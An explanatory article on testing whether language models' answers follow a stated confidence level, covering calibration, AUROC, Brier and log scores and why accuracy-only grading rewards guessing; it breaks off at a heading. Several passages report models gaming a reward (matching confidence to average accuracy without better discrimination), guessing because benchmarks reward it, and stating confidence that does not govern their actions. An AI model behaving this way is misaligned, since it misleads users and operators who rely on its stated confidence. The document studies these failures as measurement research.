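# Testing whether language models' answers follow a stated confidence level

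## What does it mean for answers to track a confidence level?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting what comes next. Given a factual question, it can write an answer and, on request, a number for how likely that answer is to be right. That number is the model's stated confidence, c. A clinic might use it to decide which answers to pass on, such as those at 95%, and which to send to a doctor, such as those at 60%. A user can also set a confidence level in the prompt, the text given to the model. One way is to state a threshold t, the confidence the model must exceed before it answers. Another is to state an error penalty L, the points lost for a wrong answer when a right one earns 1 and no answer earns 0.

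Tracking a confidence level involves two requirements that are easy to confuse. First, the stated confidence should match how often the model is right. Second, the model's behaviour should change when the prompt asks for more or less confidence. Under a higher threshold or a heavier penalty for wrong answers, the model should abstain more often (decline to answer, for example by writing "I don't know").

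A model's stated confidence can be accurate even when its decision to answer doesn't follow from it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, use a prompt that tells the model it is a careful expert test-taker, gives the scoring (plus 1 for a correct answer, minus L for an incorrect one, 0 for the word ABSTAIN) and asks for an answer with a numeric confidence. Suppose a model gets a certain kind of chemistry question right six times in ten. With L at 0.1, it answers and states 60% confidence. That confidence is accurate, and answering is sensible because it earns 0.56 points on average. Suppose L is then raised to 100, and the model gives the same answer with the same confidence. The 60% is still accurate, because the penalty doesn't change how often the model is right, but answering now loses 39.4 points on average, while ABSTAIN scores 0.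 At that penalty, answering is better than abstaining only above roughly 99% confidence, so a model that followed its stated 60% would abstain.

The exchange is invented, but real models show the same pattern. Wang and colleagues tested ten models with error penalties from 0.1 to 100 and found that neither the models' stated confidence nor their rate of abstaining changed much. In their abstract, they count both results against the models, but in their appendix they call the stable confidence desirable. The appendix is right. Confidence that fell as the penalty rose would be a worse estimate of the chance of being correct, so only the unchanging abstention rate is a fault.

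### Calibration, discrimination and confidence-sensitivity

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence are right. A model can be calibrated even if its confidence levels don't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. If it gets 62% of a test right and writes "62%" after every answer, it is perfectly calibrated.

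That model lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measure it as the probability that a correct answer receives higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. A model can also discriminate perfectly and still be badly overconfident, for example if it states 99% for its right answers and 90% for its wrong ones.

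Some real models behave much like the "62% every time" model. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) compared three confidence signals from five small Qwen2.5 models on the same 842 questions. After recalibration, stated confidence had the lowest calibration error of the three. It was also the worst at separating right answers from wrong ones, about half as good as the best signal, because it stayed near the models' average accuracy.

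Confidence-sensitivity, unlike these two properties, involves a change in the prompt. It is the degree to which a model's behaviour changes, in the right direction, when the threshold or penalty changes. A model with no confidence-sensitivity has a fixed strategy, meaning that it answers the same way at every threshold or penalty. The familiar example is always answering. Answering only the easy questions, whatever the prompt demands, is also a fixed strategy, though it can look like prudence.

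Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, describe abstention as a two-stage process in which the model forms a confidence in its answer and a policy then compares that confidence with a threshold. Calibration and discrimination concern the confidence, while sensitivity concerns how the policy responds when the threshold changes. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, point out that one agent can genuinely hold miscalibrated beliefs and act on them, while another can report probabilities that have little to do with what governs its choices. Better estimates would help the first agent but not the second.

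*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) measured the confidence of seven models, then had them bet on a prediction market, decide whether to call a search tool, and keep or drop an answer when a user objected. In the betting task, no model took the side its own confidence favoured more than 79% of the time. Across all the experiments, the fit between a model's actions and its confidence had an average correlation of 0.17 with its calibration and 0.51 with its task performance. The correlations are rough because they come from only seven models, but they are enough to show that a well-calibrated model doesn't necessarily act in line with its confidence.

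### Three readings of a model's confidence

So far, "confidence" has mostly meant a number the model writes down, but there are two other common ways to get a confidence level from a model. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, explain all three using the question "Who directed the film *Fight Club*?" (David Fincher).

The simplest is to ask. If the model writes that it is 75% confident that Fincher was the director, 75% is the reading.

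Sampling agreement is how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. A language model usually picks its words at random, favoring the more probable ones, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. If 95 runs in 100 give Fincher, the agreement is 95%, but if 40 give Fincher, 35 Sofia Coppola and 25 Quentin Tarantino, it is 40% for Fincher. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) computes it as the share of repeated runs whose answer matches the original one.

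Token probabilities are one measure of a model's confidence. A token is a word or a fragment of one, and at each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. An experimenter can present the claim that Fincher directed the film, ask for "True" or "False", and read off the probability of "True". The experimenter can also do as Kim and Kang do and take the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the model's own answer, so that long answers don't score lower merely for being long.

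Token probability and stated confidence measure different things, so it is not surprising that they differ. A token probability depends on all the text before the token. Kim and Kang tested five models on four sets of questions, keeping each answer fixed and changing only the text before it. The average token probability was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. The order of the answers also changed, and the discrimination of token probability rose from 0.568 to 0.757. Stated confidence stayed fixed, with a discrimination of 0.702, so on average it was the better signal after the bare question and the worse one after the original prompt.

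Sampling agreement has a different weakness. It measures how consistently a model gives the same answer, and a model can be consistently wrong. Xiong and colleagues describe a model that gives a wrong answer with 100% stated confidence and repeats it on every rerun, so sampling agreement is also 100%.

Stated confidence tends to bunch at the top of the scale. In the experiments by Ghosh and colleagues, 13,121 of 15,000 responses on a 0-to-100 scale were 90 or higher, so the scores do little to distinguish one question from another. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with token probabilities in 30 models. The two correlated fairly well when averaged over whole tasks (0.48), but the mean correlation across individual questions was 0.135. The question-level correlation is the relevant one here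 because a model answers or abstains on one question at a time.

Stated confidence may also reflect a model's commitment to an answer more than the answer's chance of being correct. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) removed the part of stated confidence that it shared with calibrated token probabilities. The remainder was still associated with whether the model later committed to an answer, but it barely predicted whether the answer was right. A stated number could therefore be a good guide to a model's behaviour even if it is a poor guide to accuracy.

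Pal and colleagues' results seem to point the other way. On average, stated confidence fitted the models' actions worst (0.361, where 1 is a perfect fit), behind token probabilities (0.472) and sampling agreement (0.614). But they used sampling agreement only in the task with objecting users, and stated confidence only in the betting and search tasks, so differences between the tasks may explain some of that gap. Evidence from newer models is more favourable to stated confidence. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave each model 16 differently worded requests about the same uncertain event. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses pooled.

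No single reading is best in general. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares all three for one model, GPT-4.1 mini, on 50 graduate-level science questions. Sampling agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness. Stated confidence did best when the task was to keep the surest answers and drop the rest. With so few questions, either result could be due to chance.

Keeling and Street go further and doubt whether any of the three methods reliably detects degrees of belief, even if models have them. A test of confidence-sensitivity doesn't have to settle this, because it only involves changing a number in the prompt and recording what the model does. Measuring the model's own confidence is necessary only when testing whether a particular decision was right given that confidence.

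### Three things called consistency

The word "consistency" causes more trouble in this literature than "confidence" does, because researchers use it for at least three properties.

One is sampling agreement, described above, in which the same prompt gives the same answer when run repeatedly. Xiong and colleagues call their measure self-consistency, and the name is now common.

Reported confidence should also stay stable when the request for it is reworded. Ghosh and colleagues had models report confidence as a number from 0 to 100 and, separately, as one of five labels running from "certain" to "no idea". If both formats measured the same underlying quantity, they should rank the questions in much the same order. The correlation between them was 0.126, far below the 0.60 that the researchers had set as the pass mark. The models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters (the adjustable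 numbers inside a model), and larger ones may do better.

Models' decisions can also change when a choice is reworded. Smolin and Wilder gave models the same choice in three forms: act if the event is more than 33% likely; accept a bet that wins two points if the event happens and loses one if it does not; act given that missing the event is twice as bad as a false alarm. These are equivalent for anyone who simply maximises the expected score. When the choice was presented as a bet, weaker models often acted only at a higher probability. This effect was largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model tested. Smolin and Wilder do not call the shift irrational, since a dislike of gambling would also produce it.

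The remaining property is agreement between confidence and action. Wang and colleagues measure it as policy consistency, the share of questions on which the model answers or abstains as its stated confidence implies. Ghosh and colleagues report a case where this agreement fails. In their third "format" for reporting confidence, the model chose to answer or pass, with 1 point for a right answer, minus 2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. Under that scoring, a model should answer whenever it is more than two-thirds sure. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90 or higher. Ghosh and colleagues treat this as confidence varying with the wording of the request, but passing is an action, and here it contradicts the models' stated confidence.

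A model can have any of these properties without the others. For example, a model that always gives the same wrong answer, however the question is phrased, has perfect sampling agreement and stability, but may still not account for its own uncertainty about that answer. Policy consistency compares a model's decisions with its stated confidence at one penalty, while confidence-sensitivity compares its decisions at different penalties.

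### Ten questions and four behaviours

Suppose a model faces ten questions. Its chance of being correct, p, is 0.95 on four of them, 0.6 on another three, and 0.2 on the last three. If it answers all ten, the expected number of correct answers is 3.8 from the first group, 1.8 from the second and 0.6 from the third. The total is 6.2, or an expected accuracy of 62%.

Suppose also that the model's stated confidence is exactly right, so that it gives 95%, 60% and 20% for the three groups. The model is then perfectly calibrated, but that doesn't determine which questions it answers. It might always answer, always abstain, or always answer the same subset, say the four easiest questions, regardless of the prompt. Or it might follow the threshold and answer exactly the questions on which its confidence exceeds t.

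| Behaviour | Questions answered at t = 0.1 | at t = 0.5 | at t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always answer the same subset | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Follow the threshold | 10 | 7 | 4 |

The first three rows are fixed strategies, so only the last row changes. It changes as it should, because the model drops the 0.2 questions first and the 0.6 questions next. This raises the expected accuracy of its remaining answers from 62% to 80% and then to 95%.

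At t = 0.9, the model that follows the threshold answers exactly the same questions as the model that always answers the four easiest. At t = 0.1, it behaves exactly like a model that always answers. An experimenter who tested only one of those thresholds would give a perfect score to a model whose strategy doesn't change with the threshold.

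## How is a model's stated confidence tested?

Testing a model's stated confidence requires two numbers for each answer: the stated confidence c, and a mark y, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that most current benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) already provide both. The exceptions are open-ended tasks such as writing a summary, which have many acceptable answers and no agreed definition of either number.

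The standard measures all use these pairs. They involve no threshold t or error penalty L, so they test the stated confidence but not how the model uses it.

### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

A single answer is either right or wrong, so calibration can only be measured over groups of answers. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues sorted answers by confidence into bins of equal width, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and computed the accuracy and average confidence in each bin. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, an overconfident model's lie below it, and an underconfident model's lie above it. Guo and colleagues compared two image classifiers. The average confidence of an old 5-layer design closely matched its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence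 was higher than its accuracy.

The diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin contains. If a model states 95% confidence almost every time, a large dip at 40% may come from only three answers.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accₖ − confₖ|

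Here nₖ is the number of answers in bin k, N is the total number of answers, and accₖ and confₖ are the accuracy and average confidence in the bin. The best possible ECE is 0, and an ECE of 0.15 means confidence differs from accuracy by 15 percentage points on average. For uses where poor calibration in one confidence range could do harm, Guo and colleagues also give the maximum calibration error, the largest gap between accuracy and average confidence in any bin.

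ECE measures only the gap between average confidence and accuracy within each bin, so overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin can cancel out. If a model is overconfident in every bin, ECE equals its average confidence minus its overall accuracy, and the bins add no information.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

The usual measure of discrimination is the one described earlier, the probability that a right answer receives higher confidence than a wrong one. Its name is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", and a tie counts as half:

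AUROC = P(c of the right answer > c of the wrong answer) + ½ P(the two are equal)

The rule for ties matters more for language models than for most forecasters, because their stated confidence bunches on a few round numbers.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so a model that raises all of them by the same amount keeps its score. For this reason, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration. But which measure is more useful depends on who uses the confidences. For an operator who collects them, poor discrimination is a more serious fault than poor calibration. The operator can correct calibration afterwards, but cannot separate a right answer from a wrong one by adjusting the numbers if the model gave both 95%. Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by a single fitted number, was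 often the most effective way to correct calibration.

When a user instead writes a confidence threshold into the prompt, the model has to compare its confidence with the threshold itself. Nobody can correct its confidence estimate first, so miscalibration and poor discrimination both make the results worse.

### The Brier score and the log score

Two other scores respond to both faults at once. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

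Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

On the Brier score, where lower is better, a right answer at 70% confidence scores 0.09 and a wrong one scores 0.49. A model that states 50% confidence every time scores 0.25.

The log score, which Guo and colleagues list as the negative log-likelihood, charges −ln c for a right answer and −ln(1 − c) for a wrong one:

Log score = −(1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ ln cᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − cᵢ)]

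The log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. A wrong answer at 99% confidence gets a penalty of 0.98 under the Brier score, close to the maximum of 1, but 4.61 under the log score, compared with 1.20 for a wrong answer at 70%. A single wrong answer at 100% makes the average log score infinite, so experimenters who apply it to stated confidence have to cap the values, and the result depends partly on where they set the cap.

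Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters cannot improve their expected score by stating anything other than their best estimate (*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, 2013). A rule is strictly proper if stating anything else always worsens the expected score.

The proof for the Brier score takes one line of algebra. Take a question on which the model's chance of being correct is p, and suppose it states c. With probability p the answer is right and costs (1 − c)². With probability 1 − p it is wrong and costs c². The expected cost is

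p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term on the right doesn't depend on c. The first term is zero when c = p and positive otherwise. When p = 0.6, stating 60% gives an average penalty of 0.24, while stating 90% gives 0.33.

For the log score, the expected loss is −p ln c − (1 − p) ln(1 − c). Its slope as c changes is −p/c + (1 − p)/(1 − c), which is negative when c is below p, zero at p and positive above it. So the expected loss is again lowest when c equals p, the true chance.

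Some sensible-looking scores lack this property. One is the plain distance |c − y|, used as a penalty instead of its square. At p = 0.6, the average penalty is 0.48 for stating 60% but only 0.40 for stating 100%, so a model trained on this score would learn to exaggerate its confidence. ECE isn't proper either, because stated confidences other than the true chances can also reach its best value.

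The Brier score can also be written as a loss averaged over all thresholds, but someone else applies these thresholds to c, and the model doesn't have to follow them. Answers given as numerical ranges need different scores.

### The model that says "62%" every time

The ten questions from earlier (four with a 0.95 chance of a right answer, three with 0.6 and three with 0.2) show how much the measures' results can differ. The table compares four ways of stating confidence in the same answers. The figures are long-run averages over many questions in these proportions, because results from only ten questions would depend mostly on luck.

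| Stated confidence on the 0.95, 0.6 and 0.2 questions | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, 60%, 20% (the true chances) | 0 | 0.857 | 0.139 | 0.431 |
| 62%, 62%, 62% | 0 | 0.500 | 0.236 | 0.664 |
| 97%, 97%, 97% | 0.350 | 0.500 | 0.358 | 1.351 |
| 98%, 88%, 78% | 0.270 | 0.857 | 0.264 | 0.742 |

The model that always says "62%" has a perfect ECE. All its answers fall into one bin, where the average confidence is 62% and so is the accuracy. Its reliability diagram is a single point on the diagonal. But every pair of a right and a wrong answer is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5. Its Brier score is 0.62 × 0.38² + 0.38 × 0.62² = 0.236. The model that states the true chances scores 0.4 × 0.0475 + 0.3 × 0.24 + 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.139. (Its AUROC is below 1 because it sometimes gets a 0.95 question wrong or a 0.2 question right, and no honest confidence could prevent that.)

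The difference between the two Brier scores is 0.097, and the algebra above shows where it comes from. Put all the answers with the same stated confidence c into one group, and let a be the group's accuracy. The average cost within the group is (c − a)² + a(1 − a), by the same identity as before. Now let A be the accuracy on the whole test. Averaged over all answers, a(1 − a) equals A(1 − A) minus the average of (a − A)². Therefore

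Brier score = average of (c − a)² − average of (a − A)² + A(1 − A)

Forecasters call these terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty, so the score is reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. The name "reliability" is confusing because zero is the best value. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, derives the same result from the law of total variance, which splits the variance of the outcomes into a part within the groups and a part between them.

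On the ten questions, uncertainty is 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.2356 for every model, because it depends only on accuracy. Reliability is zero for both calibrated models. For the model that states the true chances, resolution is 0.4 × 0.33² + 0.3 × 0.02² + 0.3 × 0.42² = 0.0966. The model that always says "62%" has zero resolution, because all its answers fall into one group, whose accuracy is the overall accuracy. The 0.097 difference between the two models' scores is therefore due entirely to resolution.

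According to *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, a forecast is useful if its resolution is larger than its reliability term, because it then beats always stating the average. The model in the last row of the table, which states 98%, 88% and 78%, fails this test. It ranks its answers as well as the honest model does, with the same AUROC of 0.857, but its reliability term is 0.125 and its resolution is only 0.097, so its Brier score is worse than that of the model that always states 62%. An operator who can recalibrate the numbers would still prefer the overconfident model to the constant one, and would choose wrongly by using the Brier score alone.

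Hebling Vieira quotes Yates's 1982 remark that forecasters should keep the variance of their forecasts small. But they can reduce it to zero only by stating the same number every time, which also removes any link between forecast and outcome. Hebling Vieira's version of the decomposition makes this fault in constant forecasts easier to see, because one of its terms is the squared difference between the spread of the forecasts and the spread of the outcomes. For the "62%" model, that term accounts for the entire 0.236.

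*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that every strictly proper score, not just the squared error, splits into the same three parts. Under the log score, the resolution on the ten questions is 0.664 − 0.431 = 0.233.

The uncertainty term also makes Brier scores from different tests hard to compare. On an easy test where a model gets 95% of answers right, it can score 0.0475 by stating 95% confidence every time. That is far better than the honest model's 0.139, even though the stated confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. One remedy is to report the share of the uncertainty term that the model's confidence removes. That share is 41% for the honest model on the ten questions, and zero on any test for a model that always states its average accuracy.

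Real models can state nearly the same confidence for every answer. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per question from three small open models. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 50%, and the values clustered near the top of the scale for both right and wrong answers. The researchers then trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, on a reward that gave 1 point for a right answer and subtracted the Brier score of the stated confidence. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise. The model had shifted between a few common values until they matched its average accuracy, without getting better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence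 was only 9.7% lower.

Because the Brier score is proper, stating the true chance earns the highest expected reward, but this doesn't guarantee that training will lead the model to do so. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model learns from the numbers it happens to write. Wang, Luo and colleagues prove that the push towards or away from a confidence value is proportional to how often the model already states it, so a model that almost never writes "30%" gets almost no feedback on whether it should.

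### Rewording the prompt and the answer

A high AUROC does not guarantee that confidence reflects the answer. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) shows this by simulating ten answers to each of 100,000 questions of varying difficulty. One simulated method based its confidence only on each question's difficulty, so it gave right and wrong answers to the same question identical confidence. It still had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, because right answers are more common on easy questions.

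The researchers therefore propose three further tests. Confidence should stay the same when the prompt (robustness) or the answer (stability) is reworded without changing its meaning, and it should change when the answer's meaning changes (sensitivity). "Answer sensitivity" is a clearer name for the last property here, because it avoids confusion with confidence-sensitivity, in which the threshold or penalty changes.

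To measure robustness, they hold the question fixed, vary the instruction, and keep only the prompts that led to an equivalent answer. The score is 1 minus the standard deviation of the confidences, averaged over questions. For the other two properties, they sample ten answers to one prompt and group them by meaning:

Stability = 1 − average over questions of SD(confidences in the largest group)

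Answer sensitivity = average over questions of |D(largest, smallest) − D(largest, largest)|

D is the average difference in confidence between pairs of answers, with one answer from each of the two groups named. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia ten times and answers "Canberra" seven times and "Sydney" three times. If it gives 90% confidence to every "Canberra" and 40% to every "Sydney", its stability is 1 and its answer sensitivity is 0.5. If it gives 90% to all ten answers, its stability is still 1 but its answer sensitivity is 0.

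The experiment covered ten ways of obtaining a confidence level and 11 models, with 1,000 test questions from each of four sets of factual questions. The robustness test used ten wordings of the instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". GPT-4o grouped answers by meaning, and two people who checked a sample of the groupings each approved over 96% of them. The table gives the averages over models for five of the methods on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations.

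| Source of the confidence | ECE | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Answer sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.27 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Probe on the end of the answer | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Probe on the question only | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

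Stated confidence has almost perfect robustness and stability but very little answer sensitivity. Results are similar on the other three question sets, where answer sensitivity is between 0.03 and 0.07. The high scores are less impressive than they look, because robustness and stability test whether confidence stays the same, and a model that answered "62%" every time would score 1 on both. Among the wording tests, only answer sensitivity, which changes the answer's meaning, can detect such a model.

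The bottom row shows the same problem in a real method. That probe produces its number before the model has written an answer, so the number can't depend on the answer. Yet when Xia and colleagues ranked the ten methods on each measure and averaged the ranks, the probe came first. Ignoring the answer can improve a method's average rank because several of the measures only penalise changes in confidence.

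The stability score also can't fall below 0.5, because confidences between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5. This helps to reconcile the results with the weak correlation that Ghosh and colleagues found between confidence given as a number and as a label. If nearly all values lie between 90 and 100, their standard deviation is small even when their order is close to random. The score also depends on which part of the prompt is reworded. When Xia and colleagues varied the instruction for answering, the robustness of stated confidence averaged 0.986. When they varied the request for the confidence itself, for example by changing the scale or asking for "certainty" or a phrase such as "highly likely", it fell to 0.913, which is a typical spread of about 9 percentage points for the same answer.

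Answer sensitivity doesn't account for which answer gets the higher confidence. One of the worked examples asks which type of lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters gave "convex" a stated confidence of 100% and "concave", the right answer, 0%, yet it scored a perfect 1 for both stability and answer sensitivity. Because the formula uses an absolute value, erratic confidence within the largest group can also raise the answer sensitivity score. Stability and answer sensitivity had a rank correlation of about −0.8 across the experiment, so some of the apparent sensitivity may be instability.

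A comparison in the appendix partly fills this gap. It separates cases in which the two groups of answers were both right or both wrong from cases in which only one was right. For the probability of "True", answer sensitivity was 0.231 when correctness matched and 0.347 when it differed. For stated confidence, the figures were 0.084 and 0.089, so stated confidence changed only slightly more between answers when one was right and the other wrong.

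### Supplying the answer

An experimenter can also choose the answers to test the direction of the change. In *Asking Is Not Enough*, Kim and Kang (2026) filled in an answer after the label "Guess:" in the prompt and had the model write only the probability. They later expanded the paper as *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, where they did this with five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of questions.

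The models gave low confidence to answers of the wrong kind, averaging 18% for an answer taken from another question. They were less able to distinguish correct answers from plausible mistakes. Over 12,540 pairs, they gave the correct answer an average of only 5.6 percentage points more confidence than a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. The correct answer received less confidence in 22% of the pairs and exactly the same in 46%.

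The wording of a correct answer sometimes affected confidence more than whether the answer was correct. TriviaQA lists a standard form of each answer along with accepted alternatives. The standard form received 11.4 points more confidence than the first alternative listed. When Kim and Kang used that alternative as the correct answer, the plausible wrong answers received 1.9 points more confidence than it did. Confidence was clearly not stable across equivalent answers here, whereas Xia and colleagues measured a stability of 0.99. The results probably differ because Xia and colleagues sampled their equivalent answers from the model itself, so all of them were phrasings the model tends to use, while many of TriviaQA's alternatives were not.

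On questions they had got wrong, models also rated their confidence in their own wrong answer 4.4 points higher than in another model's wrong answer, and about as high as in the correct one. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports a related result from experiments that replaced a small Qwen model's wrong answer with either the correct answer or a plausible wrong one, and examined the internal components that produce its stated confidence. That confidence depended on which answer the model had given, but hardly on whether the answer was correct.

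These models are small, and larger ones may distinguish right answers from wrong ones more sharply. Supplying answers is still the most informative of the wording tests, because it can show both that confidence changes and that it changes in the right direction. Unlike the tests of Xia and colleagues, it needs an answer key.

### How measurement choices change the result

Studies often compare how well calibrated stated confidence and token probability are. The result can depend on the text before the answer, which changes token probability even when stated confidence stays fixed. In *Asking Is Not Enough*, which covered three families of models, the ECE of stated confidence was on average 0.029 lower than the ECE of token probability when the answer followed the bare question, but 0.060 higher when the answer followed the prompt that asks for a guess and a probability.

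The expanded version found the same effect in most of its 20 combinations of model and question set. Changing the preceding text moved the difference in ECE by 0.287 on average, and in 8 combinations it changed which signal had the lower ECE. It changed which signal had the higher AUROC in 13 combinations, and in 8 of these the difference in AUROC exceeded statistical noise with both prompts. The average token probability was usually below accuracy after the bare question and above it after the longer prompt. Either gap can make the ECE of token probability large.

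The results also depend on how strictly the experimenter marks the answers. By default, Kim and Kang accepted an answer if it contained the reference answer or the reference contained it. Requiring an exact match lowered accuracy by 0.106 on average across the 15 combinations where they compared the two rules. Stated confidence was already above accuracy in all 15, so stricter marking made the models look more overconfident, although their answers had not changed. With the bare question, stricter marking changed the difference in ECE between the two signals by 0.181. With the longer prompt, both signals were already above accuracy, so lowering accuracy widened both gaps, and the difference in ECE changed by only 0.005.

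Researchers have worried more about the bins. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that ECE depends on binning choices that papers rarely justify and that its estimates are statistically biased. Studies also differ in how they assign values on the edge of a bin. Guo and colleagues would put an answer at exactly 90% in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9, while Kim and Kang would put it in the bin from 0.9 to 1. This could affect many answers from language models, which favour round numbers. In practice, binning made little difference to the comparison. Replacing the bins with other estimators moved the difference in ECE by 0.027 or less on average, and with 5 to 50 bins, the preceding text still changed which signal was better in 8 combinations.

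Kim and Kang also reviewed 12 published studies that compare stated confidence with some kind of probability, covering 15 methods. For 4 of these methods, readers have to infer what text the model was given when the probability was measured, because the paper doesn't state it. Of the other methods, 6 used a prompt that doesn't ask for confidence and 5 used one that does. Because the review was targeted, it can't show how common each practice is, but it does show that studies with apparently conflicting conclusions may have measured different things.

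A published calibration figure is therefore hard to interpret without the full prompt, the marking rule and, for token probabilities, the preceding text and the method of combining tokens. Kim and Kang ask for all of these, along with a ranking measure such as AUROC beside ECE and an interval for any difference. Developers of the major commercial models often publish no calibration figure. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, though they describe their review as an illustration rather than a survey. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 had included some. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose reporting a calibration score with every benchmark result. If that score were ECE alone, a model that always stated its average accuracy would rank first, so the Brier score or AUROC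 would have to be reported too.

The prompt also matters to anyone who uses confidence to decide which answers to accept. Kim and Kang fitted a correction to calibrate token probabilities after one prompt, then applied it to the same answers after the other prompt. Compared with a correction fitted to the right prompt, this made the Brier score worse in all 20 combinations, by an average of 0.124 in one direction and 0.149 in the other. Both exceed the 0.097 difference between the honest model and the one that gives "62%" every time. A cut-off for accepting answers therefore needs testing under the exact prompt it will be used with.

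## Why do accuracy scores reward always answering?

Calibration error, AUROC and the Brier score all need a stated confidence for each answer. But most published test results report only accuracy, the share of questions that a model gets right. Accuracy counts "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so a model loses nothing by guessing and sometimes gains a point.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this and proposed a change in how benchmarks score models. They gave statistical reasons why models hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods, after initial training on a large body of text. Later training often aims to reduce these errors, but the researchers argued that they persist in large part because of how models are graded.

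### The proof

Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0. If a model has probability p of being correct, answering earns p points on average, so it scores better than abstaining whenever p is above zero. For example, a model that guesses a stranger's birthday at random has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, so guessing earns about 0.003 points on average, compared with 0 for "I don't know."

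The preprint's version of the argument covers a model that can choose among many responses. The model assigns a probability to each possible answer key, and the key determines which responses the grader will accept. Every key accepts at least one response, so the expected scores of all the responses add up to at least 1. If there are n responses, at least one must have an expected score of 1/n or more. Every key gives abstentions 0, so an abstention never has the highest expected score, whatever probabilities the model assigns.

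Accuracy scores reward always answering whether a model is perfectly calibrated or overconfident, so better calibration alone would not make abstaining the better choice. This assumes that the grader would accept some answer. If no answer would count as right, a guess and an abstention both score 0, so guessing still does not lower the score.

On the ten questions from earlier, a model that always answers earns 6.2 points on average, an accuracy of 0.62. A model that answers only the seven it is most likely to get right earns 3.8 + 1.8 = 5.6 points, or 0.56, and one that answers only the top four earns 3.8, or 0.38. The first model's extra 0.6 points come from the three questions on which p is 0.2, where it also gives an average of 2.4 wrong answers, which don't lower its accuracy. A user who wanted only answers that are at least 90% likely to be right would need the third model, which has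 the lowest accuracy.

Kalai and colleagues similarly compare two imaginary models. One signals its uncertainty correctly and never hallucinates. The other is similar but guesses whenever it is unsure, and it scores higher on any test that grades answers only as right or wrong.

The proof shows which behaviour scores best, but not that models guess because of benchmark scores. The preprint argues for this causal link without retraining a model to test it, and says only that optimizing models for such benchmarks "may" foster hallucinations. The link is plausible, since developers compare their models on these scores and a model that abstains looks worse. But a developer can also accept lower accuracy in exchange for fewer errors, as OpenAI, where Kalai and Nachum work, has done with a model it released.

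### How benchmarks treat "I don't know"

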